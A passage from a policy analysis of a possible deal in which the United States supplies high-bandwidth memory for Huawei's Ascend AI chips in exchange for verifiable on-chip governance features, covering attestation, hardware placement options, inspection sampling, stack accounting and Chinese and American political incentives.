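Most of the components needed for attestation have therefore existed on at least one Ascend chip, but Ascend-CC assumes that the chip is trustworthy and that the cloud company runs the system that certifies public keys. It also excludes attacks that infer secrets from a chip's power use or timing. An American verifier could not accept any of these conditions, because the cloud company would be one of the parties under inspection.

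Several facts that matter for the exchange remain unknown:

- Ascend-CC describes the 910A, so it doesn't establish whether the 950 and 960 series have the same functions. They probably do, since cloud customers want them.
- It was a prototype with modified firmware. Huawei's commercial firmware may not let an outside party request a signed report.
- Huawei, or a factory working for it, puts the root key into each chip. Outsiders don't know whether anyone keeps a copy.
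- Dhar and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion weights and found that one 910A couldn't hold a model of 70 billion. Large clusters would also need protected links between chips, and it is unclear whether current Ascend chips have them.

### Where the feature could go

The Ascend's existing security functions are on Huawei's own die. Petrie and Aarne also consider a separate processor, the network card and the HBM stack as possible locations.

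| Place | What it could observe | Who could make it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's own die | Everything the chip does | Huawei and SMIC | The party under inspection controls it |
| Separate guarantee processor | Whatever data passes through it | Either side, or both | Easier to disconnect from the chip |
| Network card | Traffic to and from other servers | Any network supplier | Misses work inside a server |
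| HBM base die | All reads and writes to that stack | The memory maker | Current stacks lack the circuits |

**Huawei's own die** is the quickest place to start because Huawei could add simple functions through a firmware update. Signals that stay on the die are also hard to alter. A new hardware block would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding one to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips without it would then remain useful for the most advanced work for about three or four more years.

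**A guarantee processor** is a small, separate chip that checks the AI chip's activity against agreed rules. It can be much simpler than the AI chip, so its designers could publish the whole design without revealing Huawei's trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to repeat a small sample of the AI chip's calculations, which for Blackwell would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. They think the most reliable arrangement is an "interlock", in which all data must pass through the guarantee processor to reach the AI chip. The verifier could then check the AI chip's activity without knowing how the chip works internally.

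An interposer could do a similar job. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) describes an interposer whose logic circuits check every memory request from the chips mounted on it and block any that break the rules. A trusted factory could make the interposer on a cheap, older process of 65 or 90 nanometres. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) recommends the approach for AI hardware that combines dies from several suppliers, some of which may have weak security. For the exchange, a trusted company would have to supply the interposer, and Huawei would have to redesign its package around it. The interposer would also have to inspect up to 4 TB/s of memory traffic in a 950DT without slowing the chip, far more than any network card handles.

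**The network card** connects a server to the rest of the cluster, and operators can replace it without touching the AI chips. Amazon already installs its own cards in some Nvidia systems. Modern cards can process about 100 GB/s and have their own processors and encryption circuits. But the fastest links connect chips directly to one another, and traffic on those links would not pass through the card. An H100 exchanges data with its neighbours this way at 900 GB/s.

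Network equipment could also check a cluster without relying on any chip that one side controls. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre to record hashes of the traffic. An auditor can later demand the original data behind a hash, and a secure facility checks it for banned work. The team expects that a small group of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. This approach would suit Ascend well because it requires no change to the chips, but it covers only traffic crossing the data centre's boundary, and inspectors must be sure they have found every cable.

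### The base die of the memory stack

If the feature were in the HBM stack, a company outside China would make it, and Washington would deliver it with the memory. Petrie and Aarne find HBM promising because it holds the data a chip is working on, every leading AI chip needs it, few companies can make it, and the same design could serve many kinds of chip.

In HBM3E and earlier generations, the base die mostly relays commands and data between the processor and the DRAM layers above it. A memory controller on the processor decides which part of the DRAM to open and when to read, write or refresh it (DRAM cells lose their charge and need regular rewriting). Manufacturers have made these base dies on a DRAM process, which is good for storage but poor for complex logic. According to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026), manufacturers moved the HBM4 base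 die to a logic process, which leaves room for extra circuits, including some or all of the memory controller.

*Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026) estimates how much room these functions would need. Moving only the maintenance commands, such as refresh, to the base die took 0.24 mm² and 0.12 watts and did not reduce bandwidth. Moving the entire controller and replacing the wide connection to the processor with a narrower, faster one took about 7 mm². The new connection used roughly 5 mm² of that, and the controller used about 2 mm², or 2% of a 110 mm² footprint. This version added at least 20 nanoseconds to each memory access and, with a 16-layer stack, made the hottest layer 4.5°C warmer, still under the operating limit. The figures come from simulations and scaled-up circuit designs, not from a working stack.

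They suggest a small monitor would fit. *AMMA* (2026), a proposal for doing AI calculations inside the base die, is more cautious. It treats area and power as strict limits because the base die sits beneath DRAM layers that produce a lot of heat. Those limits matter much more for a feature that repeats the chip's calculations than for one that counts and signs.

#### What a programmable base die could observe

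The simplest feature would be a secret key and a circuit for signing replies, both on the memory stack's base die. Packaging bonds the stacks permanently beside the processor, so identifying a stack would nearly identify the chip. The replies would have to pass through Huawei's compute die, which could block or delay them but couldn't forge them or make them arrive sooner. The speed-of-light check on location would therefore still work, as long as the key stayed in the stack. This is the base die's main advantage over a feature on Huawei's own die, where Huawei controls both the key and everything around it.

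A programmable base die could also count the data moving in and out of its memory stack. Each of the 950DT's four stacks handles about 1 TB/s, or 86,000 TB a day, which is too much to record but easy to count. The count would be a poor measure of computation. Running at full memory speed for a day, a 950DT would perform about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations if it were generating text for a single user, and 8.6 × 10¹⁹, or 125 times as many, on a task that also kept its compute dies fully busy.

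The pattern of memory traffic might be more informative than its volume. During inference, a chip reads the model's weights repeatedly without changing them, while during training it keeps rewriting them. If a base die detected large regions of memory being rewritten this way, that would be some evidence of training. It would not be conclusive, because each base die can monitor only its own stack's share of the chip's memory, and chips also constantly write other data, including the KV cache.

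Petrie and Aarne suggest going further, with a processor in the stack that takes snapshots of memory or repeats randomly chosen calculations to check that the chip is doing what its owner claims. The processor would have to be able to interpret the way Huawei's software arranges data. Huawei could also encrypt data before storing it, making it unreadable to the processor. By Petrie and Aarne's rule of thumb of 75 operations per byte, encrypting all of a 950DT's memory traffic would take about 30% of its computing power, compared with 11% for an H100. Special encryption circuits would sharply reduce that share, so a verifier couldn't count on the computing burden to deter Huawei from encrypting.

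#### Why current stacks can't do it

Petrie and Aarne found that HBM has little or no programmable computing ability today, although Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add some. HBM4's logic process provides space for a governance feature, but the memory makers would still have to design, test and produce it. A circuit that only stored a key and signed replies might be small enough to fit on an HBM3E base die, but adding it would mean revising a finished product for a single restricted customer.

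The most ambitious designs also need Huawei's cooperation. If the base die contained the full memory controller, a processor couldn't use the memory without going through that controller, so a monitor there would be difficult to bypass. But Huawei would have to redesign the compute die to add the matching narrow connection. HBM with a passive monitor could keep the ordinary connection and would work with an Ascend chip like normal HBM.

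Washington would most likely offer HBM3 or HBM3E, but the base dies with room for a monitor come with HBM4, which Washington has more reason to withhold. Memory makers could put HBM3E layers on a logic base die, but that would be a special product with its own development schedule, so a base-die feature is unlikely to be ready for deliveries in 2027. Beijing would also have to accept a foreign logic chip with access to the data in its AI systems.

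### Trusting a chip made by the party under inspection

Attestation works well for Nvidia's cloud customers because Nvidia is independent of the cloud provider they don't trust. For Ascend chips, Huawei would design the chip, write and sign the firmware, create the keys and supply the list of them. Beijing has considerable influence over Huawei. If Huawei kept copies of the keys, it could sign reports on behalf of chips that were somewhere else or didn't exist. It could also sign firmware that reported false numbers. Every signature would be valid, so the cryptography wouldn't reveal the problem.

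Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call untrusted suppliers a severe security challenge for features built into chips, and warn that states might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers and reaches a similar view. Companies that want to avoid licence costs would mostly attack the software, which existing protections can address. Well-funded groups could physically attack some chips. States have laboratories that can open a chip and modify its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive. The greater danger from a state is a hidden flaw introduced during design or production, because every chip would then have it.

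A foreign verifier would therefore need grounds for trust that don't come from Huawei. Four remedies could provide some, and each leaves a gap.

#### Open designs

Huawei is very unlikely to publish the full design of an Ascend chip, but it could publish the design of the small security circuit that handles cryptographic keys and reports. It could also adopt an open-source design that outsiders have already examined, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Anyone could then look for flaws, and each side could insist on changes.

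Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that experts can miss a deliberate weakness even in a published design. They cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They recommend that rival states develop the design together and justify each choice, so that neither can add a weakness unnoticed. Even if the design is perfect, someone still has to check that the chips SMIC makes match it.

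#### Random physical inspection

Inspectors could take chips at random, scan their circuits and compare them with the agreed design. If a fraction *f* of chips is altered and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose Huawei gets a million stacks, enough for 250,000 950DT packages, and loses a fifth of the packages in assembly. If 1% of the 200,000 working chips are altered, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including an altered one. If only 0.1% are altered, the sample would need to be about 3,000. Examining a chip may destroy it, and at the roughly $37,000 Huawei was quoting for a 950DT card, these samples would cost $11 million and $111 million.

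A flaw in the design itself would be in every chip, so a handful of samples would contain it, but recognising it would be difficult. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to its design among the problems researchers still need to solve. Even a perfect scan of the security circuit would reveal little about the rest of an Ascend chip, which might be able to bypass the circuit.

Visits to data centres would help with a different kind of cheating. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly showed inspectors fake servers with genuine-looking serial numbers after the real servers had gone to China. Attestation would make this much harder, because a fake server lacks the key needed to answer a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, and rate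 this as highly effective, although exporters don't do it yet. Owners of Ascend chips could send the chosen chips to a jointly run laboratory, which would give inspectors their random sample and confirm that the owners still had the chips.

#### Jointly made parts

The United States and China could each make some of the parts. Aarne and Petrie describe a chip with two security processors, one made by each side, that do the same job. The chip locks if their outputs differ, so Huawei couldn't falsify a report unless the American-made processor produced the same one, and neither side could hide a working backdoor in its own part. Aarne and Petrie think duplicating the security parts might raise the overhead from about 5% of a chip's cost to 10%, or roughly an extra $1,850 on a $37,000 card.

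The HBM base die and the interposer are natural candidates for the foreign-made part, because Huawei would have to connect its processor through them. But if the foreign processor and Huawei's must agree, either side could stop the chips by making its own processor disagree. Adding a third processor and taking a majority vote would reduce that risk, if both sides could find a third country they trusted to make it. The mechanism that compares the answers would also need protection from tampering.

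#### Tamper-evident enclosures

A sealed case around a chip, server or rack can show whether someone has opened it. Tamper-evident seals and constant video are already standard for monitoring nuclear material, and Petrie and Aarne think inspectors could adapt them to data centres fairly simply. A more advanced case contains a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties generate the chip's key. Cutting the mesh changes those properties and destroys the key, so the chip can no longer sign valid reports. No factory has to store the key, but the verifier would still have to trust the circuit that reads the mesh.

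Ansari argues that evidence of tampering is the right standard for agreements between states, because stopping a state laboratory from opening a chip is probably impossible. Petrie and Aarne agree that states could likely defeat the best current enclosures, but doubt that anyone could tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed. An enclosure must also let out the heat of a chip that can use 1,200 watts. An enclosure around many chips is easier to build, but it must stay shut when one of them fails.

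An enclosure protects a chip only once it is sealed, so it can't correct a flaw that Huawei built in or protect a key that Huawei copied beforehand. Outsiders would therefore be most useful when the key goes into the chip. If inspectors from both sides watched that step and each recorded the public keys, neither side would depend on Huawei for the list. Petrie and Aarne suggest the same approach for guarantee processors, with every party that monitors production publishing its own list so that others could compare them. Combined with random returns, this would give a foreign verifier some independent grounds for believing a chip's identity and location. It would give much less support to claims about computation or workload, which depend on firmware that Huawei writes.

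## How memory deliveries could be tied to working features

Nobody appears to have published a plan to trade HBM for governance features on Chinese AI chips. The closest proposals are a plan to sell more American chips to friendly countries and a draft treaty for monitoring most of the world's AI chips. The United States has also twice allowed Nvidia to sell chips to China on conditions, but none of the conditions concerned a feature on the chip. Together, these proposals, the conditional sales and the stack-counting rules that BIS wrote in 2024 contain most of what an exchange would need.

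### Conditional sales so far

Nvidia's H20 was slow enough to comply with US export limits, but the Trump administration halted its sale to China in April 2025. The administration agreed in July to let sales resume, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China in return for licences. Fortune (2025) reported that he had asked for 20%. Few sales followed, and Nvidia put its H20 revenue at about $50 million for the quarter to October 2025.

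According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, Trump announced a similar deal for the H200 on 8 December 2025, this time for 25% of revenue. The H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, according to the same source. The government collects its share through a 25% tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

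The Bureau of Industry and Security added security conditions in its January 2026 rule:

- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.
- The total computing power sold to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers have received in the same product.
- The sales must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers.
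- The buyer must screen its own customers and secure the building. The seller must list any remote users from China and six other countries.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, on US soil, before it leaves.

The laboratory confirms only that the chip is no faster than the seller declared. The other conditions rest on certificates and supporting documents. For example, a Chinese cloud company that rents out H200s is not allowed to pass models trained on them to undisclosed users, but BIS would struggle to notice if it did. Ansari finds the same weakness in chip controls generally, which assume that someone can check how a chip is used after the sale but provide no means of doing so.

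Washington approved ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but deliveries were still negligible in July (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) described the first arrivals in August and reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Several large companies eventually got about 10,000 each before Nvidia halted shipments. American licences alone were not enough to make the trade work, because Beijing had restricted imports.

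Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* makes the best-developed proposal for trading looser controls for security features. Under the rules of early 2025, a company in a partly restricted country could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga would cut that limit to 200 in countries where smuggling is likely, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features. To qualify under the draft rule, companies could either let BIS check regularly that a chip had not moved to a banned destination or make the chip much less useful for banned work. Either feature would have to resist tampering or reveal it, and BIS could revoke the certificate.

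Burga cites a successful precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if its owner encrypted it well enough. But the proposal excludes China, on the grounds that a determined state could get around any such feature. That objection is even stronger for Ascend chips, because Huawei would build the feature itself. Burga's scheme is safer for Washington because it tightens the rules first and loosens them only for better chips, so controls would be no weaker than before if the features failed. In the HBM exchange, a failed feature would leave China with computing power that the current ban denies it, so the size of each delivery matters a great deal.

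*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar bargain to whole countries. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would allow sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment only to parties whose chips are monitored. Inspectors would have continuing physical access at first, and on-chip features would later take over some of their work. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist.

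### The steps of an exchange

BIS and Huawei, or technical teams acting for them, would first write a specification that sets out which chip models count, what each chip must prove, how quickly it must answer a challenge and how many chips may fail to answer. For deliveries in 2027, the chips could realistically prove their identity and rough location.

Burga wants BIS to set goals and judge each design on its merits, because officials would struggle to write precise rules for features that nobody has built yet. An American chip company can accept that discretion. Huawei would probably see it as a pretext for withholding memory, so a deal with Huawei needs numerical standards wherever the two sides can agree on them. For example, it might require 99% of registered chips to answer a monthly challenge.

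Memory makers would then send a trial batch of 40,000 stacks, enough to fill 10,000 Ascend 950DT packages. At an 80% packaging yield, these would make 8,000 chips with a total of about 4,000 H100e, so Washington would lose little if the trial went badly. Inspectors would watch the keys being installed, challenge the chips remotely and take some of them apart. Aarne and Petrie suggest thorough tests on about one finished device in 1,000, but that would be only eight chips in this batch, so the trial would need a much higher rate. At full scale, one in 1,000 would be enough to detect large frauds but not small ones. If 1,000 of 800,000 chips had been altered, a sample of 800 would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

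The trial would also measure Huawei's packaging yield, which matters for every later count. Observing 10,000 packages would give the yield to within about one percentage point. But Huawei would gain from a low result, because it could then claim more failures than it had. The yield would also improve over time, so inspectors would have to measure it again during each instalment.

After a successful trial, BIS would license a year's supply in instalments, on the condition that each one could ship only after BIS had confirmed the results of the previous one. The memory makers would ship straight to the packaging plant, as BIS's exception for less dense HBM already requires. BIS could also borrow the laboratory step from the H200 rule and have an independent laboratory, perhaps in South Korea, confirm the memory's generation and record a serial number for every stack.

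Huawei would register each finished chip, recording its public key, the serial numbers of its four memory stacks and the data centre due to receive it. Aarne and Petrie give three reasons for keeping such a register. Inspectors need to know who has which chip before they can look for tampering, governments can punish a violation only if they can trace it to somebody, and a register helps inspectors find large stockpiles of chips that lack the features. Aarne and Petrie also recommend that someone other than the manufacturer test the chips, and that customers receive chips at random so that nobody can steer a compromised batch to a chosen buyer.

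The checks would continue after that. Avellar and Grunewald recommend constant remote location checks, video inspections when something looks wrong, and visits for the most serious cases. Video is weaker evidence than a visit because an operator can stage it or generate it with AI. Avellar and Grunewald also describe BIS as underfunded and equipped with outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for 2027 would fix this. Automatic checks and accredited private auditors would therefore have to do most of the monitoring.

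Any such scheme has to handle chips that stop responding. As Burga points out, such a chip may not have moved, but its owner can no longer show that it is still in place. The specification should treat the chip as missing until Huawei produces it for inspection.

The last step is to decide the size of the next instalment. BIS could send as many new stacks as inspectors had accounted for in the previous delivery. Suppose the instalments start at a million stacks and Huawei diverts 5% of each:

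| Instalment | Stacks delivered | Stacks diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 950,000 | 47,500 |
| 3 | 902,500 | 45,100 |
| 4 | 857,400 | 42,900 |
| Total | 3,709,900 | 185,500 |

Huawei would hide about 185,000 stacks but lose about 290,000 that it would have received by complying. The rule would penalise honest mistakes too, so it would need a small tolerance, such as the 1% that BIS already allows for returned stacks. The rule would also work only for losses that inspectors can detect.

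Quick checks would protect Washington more than small instalments. Suppose the checks on the finished chips end four months after the memory arrives. At four million stacks a year, about 1.3 million delivered stacks would always be awaiting clearance, enough for about 133,000 H100e. Monthly deliveries wouldn't reduce that amount if each arrived before the previous one had cleared. If BIS waited for each instalment to clear, there could be only three deliveries a year, and each would have to be 1.3 million stacks to maintain the same supply. Cutting the delay to two months would halve the amount awaiting clearance.

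### Why the leverage works at first and then fades

Each 950DT uses four memory stacks, and once Huawei has bonded them into a package, it can't readily move them to another. If the supplier stops, Huawei can finish only the chips for which it already has memory. A chipmaking machine is a much worse bargaining tool because it keeps producing for years after delivery. BIS could halt memory shipments without China's agreement or a visit to a Chinese data centre.

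The threat covers only chips that Huawei has not yet made, and three things weaken it over time.

Stockpiling is the easiest risk to control. The research firm Rhodium Group says slow American action let Chinese companies build up reserves of HBM, and delivering the memory in instalments would prevent a similar rush. Inspectors could also count the unpackaged stacks at Huawei's plant, and BIS could subtract that number from the next delivery. But Huawei could use the imported stacks immediately and store its Chinese-made ones somewhere else, where the inspectors would miss them.

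Domestic supply is a bigger problem. Four million imported stacks a year would make 800,000 chips with a total memory bandwidth of 3.2 million TB/s. Epoch AI estimates 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, which would add about 1 million TB/s, so the imports would provide 77% of the total. Epoch AI expects Chinese supply to grow ninefold by 2028, which would reduce the imports' share to about 27%. Losing the imports would still hurt Huawei then, but it could keep making chips without them.

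Chips that Huawei has already delivered keep running whatever BIS does. If memory arrives in equal instalments, the second doubles the number of chips Huawei has built with it, but the eighth adds only a seventh, so the supplier's leverage shrinks with each delivery. Some designers would extend that leverage by making chips need a periodic operating licence. Burga mentions such licences, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that an overseer could decline to renew one if a chip was found in the wrong place. Huawei would write the firmware that enforced the licence on an Ascend chip, so Washington couldn't rely on it.

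Scher and colleagues warn that a party to their treaty might build up its supply of chips and then withdraw. The same temptation exists here, and it is strongest near the end, because once Huawei can predict when imports will stop mattering, it has little reason to keep the features working beyond that date. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their system would not stop a country with its own chip factories from leaving the feature off new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also doubts that shared export controls could survive a member's later decision to break the agreement.

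Washington could offset some of the decay by first asking for the concessions that are most valuable and hardest to reverse, such as independent key lists and a register of older chips, which would still be useful after deliveries ended. It could also improve the offer over time. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed that BIS base performance limits for chip exports on a yearly intelligence assessment of what China can make itself. For memory, BIS could allow the generation just above the best CXMT was producing in volume. Huawei would keep wanting the imports, but Washington would have to release better memory every year to get the same features.

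### Counting stacks in and chips out

Inspectors can compare the memory that enters Huawei's packaging plant with the chips that come out of it. Over any period, the following should hold:

opening stock + deliveries = stacks in registered chips + stacks in failed packages + closing stock + unexplained stacks

Suppose SK Hynix and Samsung deliver four million stacks for the 950DT, and Huawei has used them all by the end of the year. At four stacks per chip, that is enough for one million packages. If 80% of the packages work, Huawei should register 800,000 chips and report 200,000 failures.

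If the true yield is 85%, Huawei makes 850,000 working chips but can register 800,000 and report 200,000 failures, of which only 150,000 are real. The totals still balance, but Huawei has hidden 50,000 chips, or about 25,000 H100e. For comparison, DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia would hold more than three times as many. Each percentage point of yield represents 10,000 chips. AI Frontiers assumes a yield of 70% and Epoch AI assumes 80%, so an inspector with only published figures could miss 100,000 chips.

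Inspectors need the failed packages themselves, because counting other parts would not reveal whether Huawei had falsely reported a working package as a failure. Each package also needs two compute dies and one interposer, but the false report would account for those parts as well as the memory.

If Huawei had to hand over every failed package, it would be 50,000 short in this example. If it filled the gap with fakes, they would make up a quarter of the packages handed over, and a random sample of 11 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. Real failures from elsewhere would be harder to spot. At the true yield of 85%, the 240,000 chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese memory would leave about 42,000 failed packages, enough to cover most of the shortfall. Inspectors would therefore have to open the sampled packages and match the stacks' serial numbers to the memory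 makers' lists.

A trusted facility should then destroy the failures, as Aarne and Petrie recommend, because some may be usable. A package with one dead stack might still run on the other three. If Huawei returned enough failures to meet the 1% tolerance of the existing exception, the number of unexplained stacks would fall to 40,000, enough for about 8,000 working chips instead of 50,000.

Inspectors could also watch the final test, where Huawei learns which packages work. If the keys went into the chips at that station, it would be hard for a chip to pass the test without being registered. Occasional visits would be less reliable. An inspector would need to see about 6,000 packages, two to three days' output, to measure the yield to within a percentage point, and Huawei could deliberately run the line badly during the visit. Permanent cameras or instruments on the test machines would avoid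 this problem.

About 77,000 stacks arrive each week, so a one-week timing error in the opening or closing stock count could also hide about 15,000 chips. Sealing storage and counting stock at every site on the same day would remove most of that error.

None of these checks would reveal a second packaging line somewhere else. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests watching a plant's purchases for undeclared materials and comparing the building with its design to find secret rooms. Huawei could supply a hidden line only with stacks taken from the declared line or with memory from another source. An accurate count of stacks at the declared plant would therefore keep imported memory out of a hidden line, but it wouldn't keep out Chinese memory.

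### Which chips the features would cover

The simplest deal would require governance features only on chips that contain imported memory. A broader deal would require them on every new Ascend chip, including the 950PR and chips with Chinese HBM. The figures in the table are rough calculations that apply a quota of four million stacks to Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's 2026 output.

| Chips that must carry the features | Computing power covered | What a verifier could conclude | What would remain unknown |
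|---|---|---|---|
| Those with imported memory | 400,000 H100e, or 31–44% of the year's Ascend output | Nearly all the licensed memory is in known chips, in their declared regions | What the rest of Huawei's chips are doing |
| All new Ascends | 0.9–1.3 million H100e | Roughly how fast Huawei's computing power is growing, and where it goes | Older Ascends and other companies' chips |
| All new Ascends, plus a register of old ones | At least 490,000 H100e more | Roughly how much Ascend computing power exists | Unregistered old chips and other companies' chips |
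| All Chinese AI chips | No reliable estimate | Roughly how much Chinese-made computing power exists | Smuggled chips, and those rented abroad |

The share in the first row depends on how Huawei uses the memory. If all of it goes into additional chips, the registered chips make up 31% of the year's computing power. If Huawei upgrades its 950PRs first, the share rises to 44%, because chips that would have had no features now have them. The second case is best for Washington, since it puts more chips in the register and adds very little new computing power.

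Covering only imported memory is practical because inspectors know exactly how many stacks arrived. But they could conclude very little about Chinese AI as a whole. A company could train a model on unregistered 910Cs and use the registered 950DTs only to answer customers, and every registered chip would pass its checks. An agreement to limit large training runs would need much wider coverage. Scher and colleagues would ban unmonitored groups of chips with more than 16 H100e, which is equivalent to only 32 950DTs.

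Covering all new Ascends closes that gap slowly, as older chips wear out or fall behind, but it makes the counting much harder. For example, if CXMT's HBM yield is between 20% and 30%, as Reuters' sources say, an estimate of its output based on the midpoint could be wrong by a fifth. That would be about 48,000 of Huawei's 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, almost as many as the five-point error in packaging yield could hide among 800,000 imported-memory chips.

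For the 950PR, counting memory probably wouldn't work, because CXMT makes similar memory in huge quantities for other products. Inspectors would have to count SMIC's compute dies instead. If they estimated that 35% of the dies on a wafer worked and the true figure was 40%, Huawei could make about 150,000 more 950s than they expected in a year like 2026.

Neither version covers the chips that already exist. Huawei built about 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, which together amount to nearly 490,000 H100 equivalents. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of older chips based on manufacturers' records, which in this case would be Huawei's. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could not trace the owners of about 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 1.12 million were in China. It also reports that satellites reliably find data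 centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Satellites would probably find 50,000 hidden Ascends in one building, but might miss them if they were spread over ten or twenty sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a government has to search for hidden chips only once if it can track every new one from then on. They think tracking is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. That is true for most of the world but less so for China, where SMIC makes dies and CXMT is learning to make HBM. Huawei's Chinese rivals are also likely to take a growing share of CXMT's HBM, so a deal with Huawei alone would cover a shrinking share of China's AI chip output.

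Washington would find it hard to start with the narrow deal and widen it later, because it would be asking Huawei for more just as the memory was becoming less important. A wider deal would have to set, before the first large delivery, the dates for adding the 950PR, the chips with Chinese HBM and the older 910Cs, and make later deliveries depend on meeting those dates.

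## Whether Beijing, Washington and the memory makers would agree

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that Beijing wanted looser controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Beijing was concerned that the controls kept companies such as Huawei from developing their own AI chips, according to a Reuters summary on TechCentral. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and neither government immediately commented.

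Beijing's request for high-bandwidth memory may have been partly a tactic. RANE (2025), a risk-analysis firm, sees it as part of a pattern. Beijing had just persuaded Washington to lift curbs on chip-design software and Nvidia's H20, so it had good reason to see what else it could get. But Beijing probably did want the memory. RANE notes that Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C already beat the H20 in processing performance but lacked its memory bandwidth.

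No later Chinese request for HBM appears to have become public. Neither government mentioned export controls in its account of the results of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found this strange, because Xi had regularly raised the controls with President Biden. He thinks Beijing has become more confident that China can make its own chips.

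Another explanation, from Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, is that both governments keep quiet because their domestic critics would attack anything that looked like a concession. Huawei was raising the price of its fast-memory chips that same month, which supports his view. In November, after Washington tightened its rules again, Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times (*US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026) that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan.

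The best precedent for the exchange is the May 2024 talks on AI safety in Geneva, where Chinese officials tied progress on safety to the unwinding of American chip controls, according to former Biden officials. Beijing seems to have been offering general cooperation, though, and nobody has reported an offer to let foreigners verify anything about Chinese chips.

### The foreign chips that Beijing restricted

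Chinese companies bought about a million H20s in 2024, more than twice their purchases of Huawei's 910B. When Washington allowed sales to resume in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators wrote to leading companies asking why they were using the H20 instead of domestic chips, and told them not to use it for government or national-security work. RANE thinks the main aim was to protect Chinese chipmakers. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes a similar earlier measure, the 2024 energy-efficiency rules that technically barred new H20 installations, whether or not anyone enforced them.

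The H200 did little better. Beijing resisted the sales at first, then let a few companies buy limited quantities. In May, LatestLY's *Korean Chipmakers Face Critical Trade-offs over China Exports Post Trump-Xi Talks* (2026) reported that each licensed Chinese firm could buy up to 75,000 chips, but those that received any got only a fraction of that. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34% to 21% this year, according to The Korea Times.

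These cases are weak evidence that Beijing would refuse HBM. The H20 and H200 compete with Ascend chips, whereas HBM sold separately would be used to make Ascend chips. A government that wants Chinese data centres to run on Chinese processors has a reason to block the H20 and H200 but welcome the memory.

Security objections are harder to dismiss because they apply to both memory and governance features. In May 2023, China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron after a security review. In July 2025, it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American proposals to put location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. If Washington requested location checks on Ascend chips, it would be asking Huawei to build in a function that Beijing has already treated as a threat in Nvidia's chips.

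Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) makes a Chinese academic version of the objection. It discusses a draft American rule, withdrawn in March, that would have put conditions on chip sales worldwide. It argues that location checks would bring foreign servers within reach of American regulators, and that inspections would challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security. The article isn't government policy, and it concerns American chips in places such as Europe and Southeast Asia, but American checks on Chinese chips inside China would be much more intrusive.

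The Fudan article also criticises the transparency as one-way, which suggests that Beijing might ask for the same information about American chips. Washington would almost certainly refuse, because American companies have far more chips to disclose. Beijing would find it easier to accept a third-country inspector who reported only agreed facts, though this would still let outsiders into its data centres.

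### What Huawei, CXMT and the Chinese state would gain and lose

Huawei would gain the most. It could buy HBM legally for much less than smugglers charge, and could turn chips with slow memory into ones that sell for about three times as much. But Washington would learn from stack counts and chip registrations how many 950DTs Huawei makes, what share of its packages fail and which data centres buy the working ones. Inspectors who opened failed packages would also find any smuggled stacks in them. That would matter if Huawei plans to use Samsung and SK Hynix memory in most of its 960DTs, as it has reportedly told customers.

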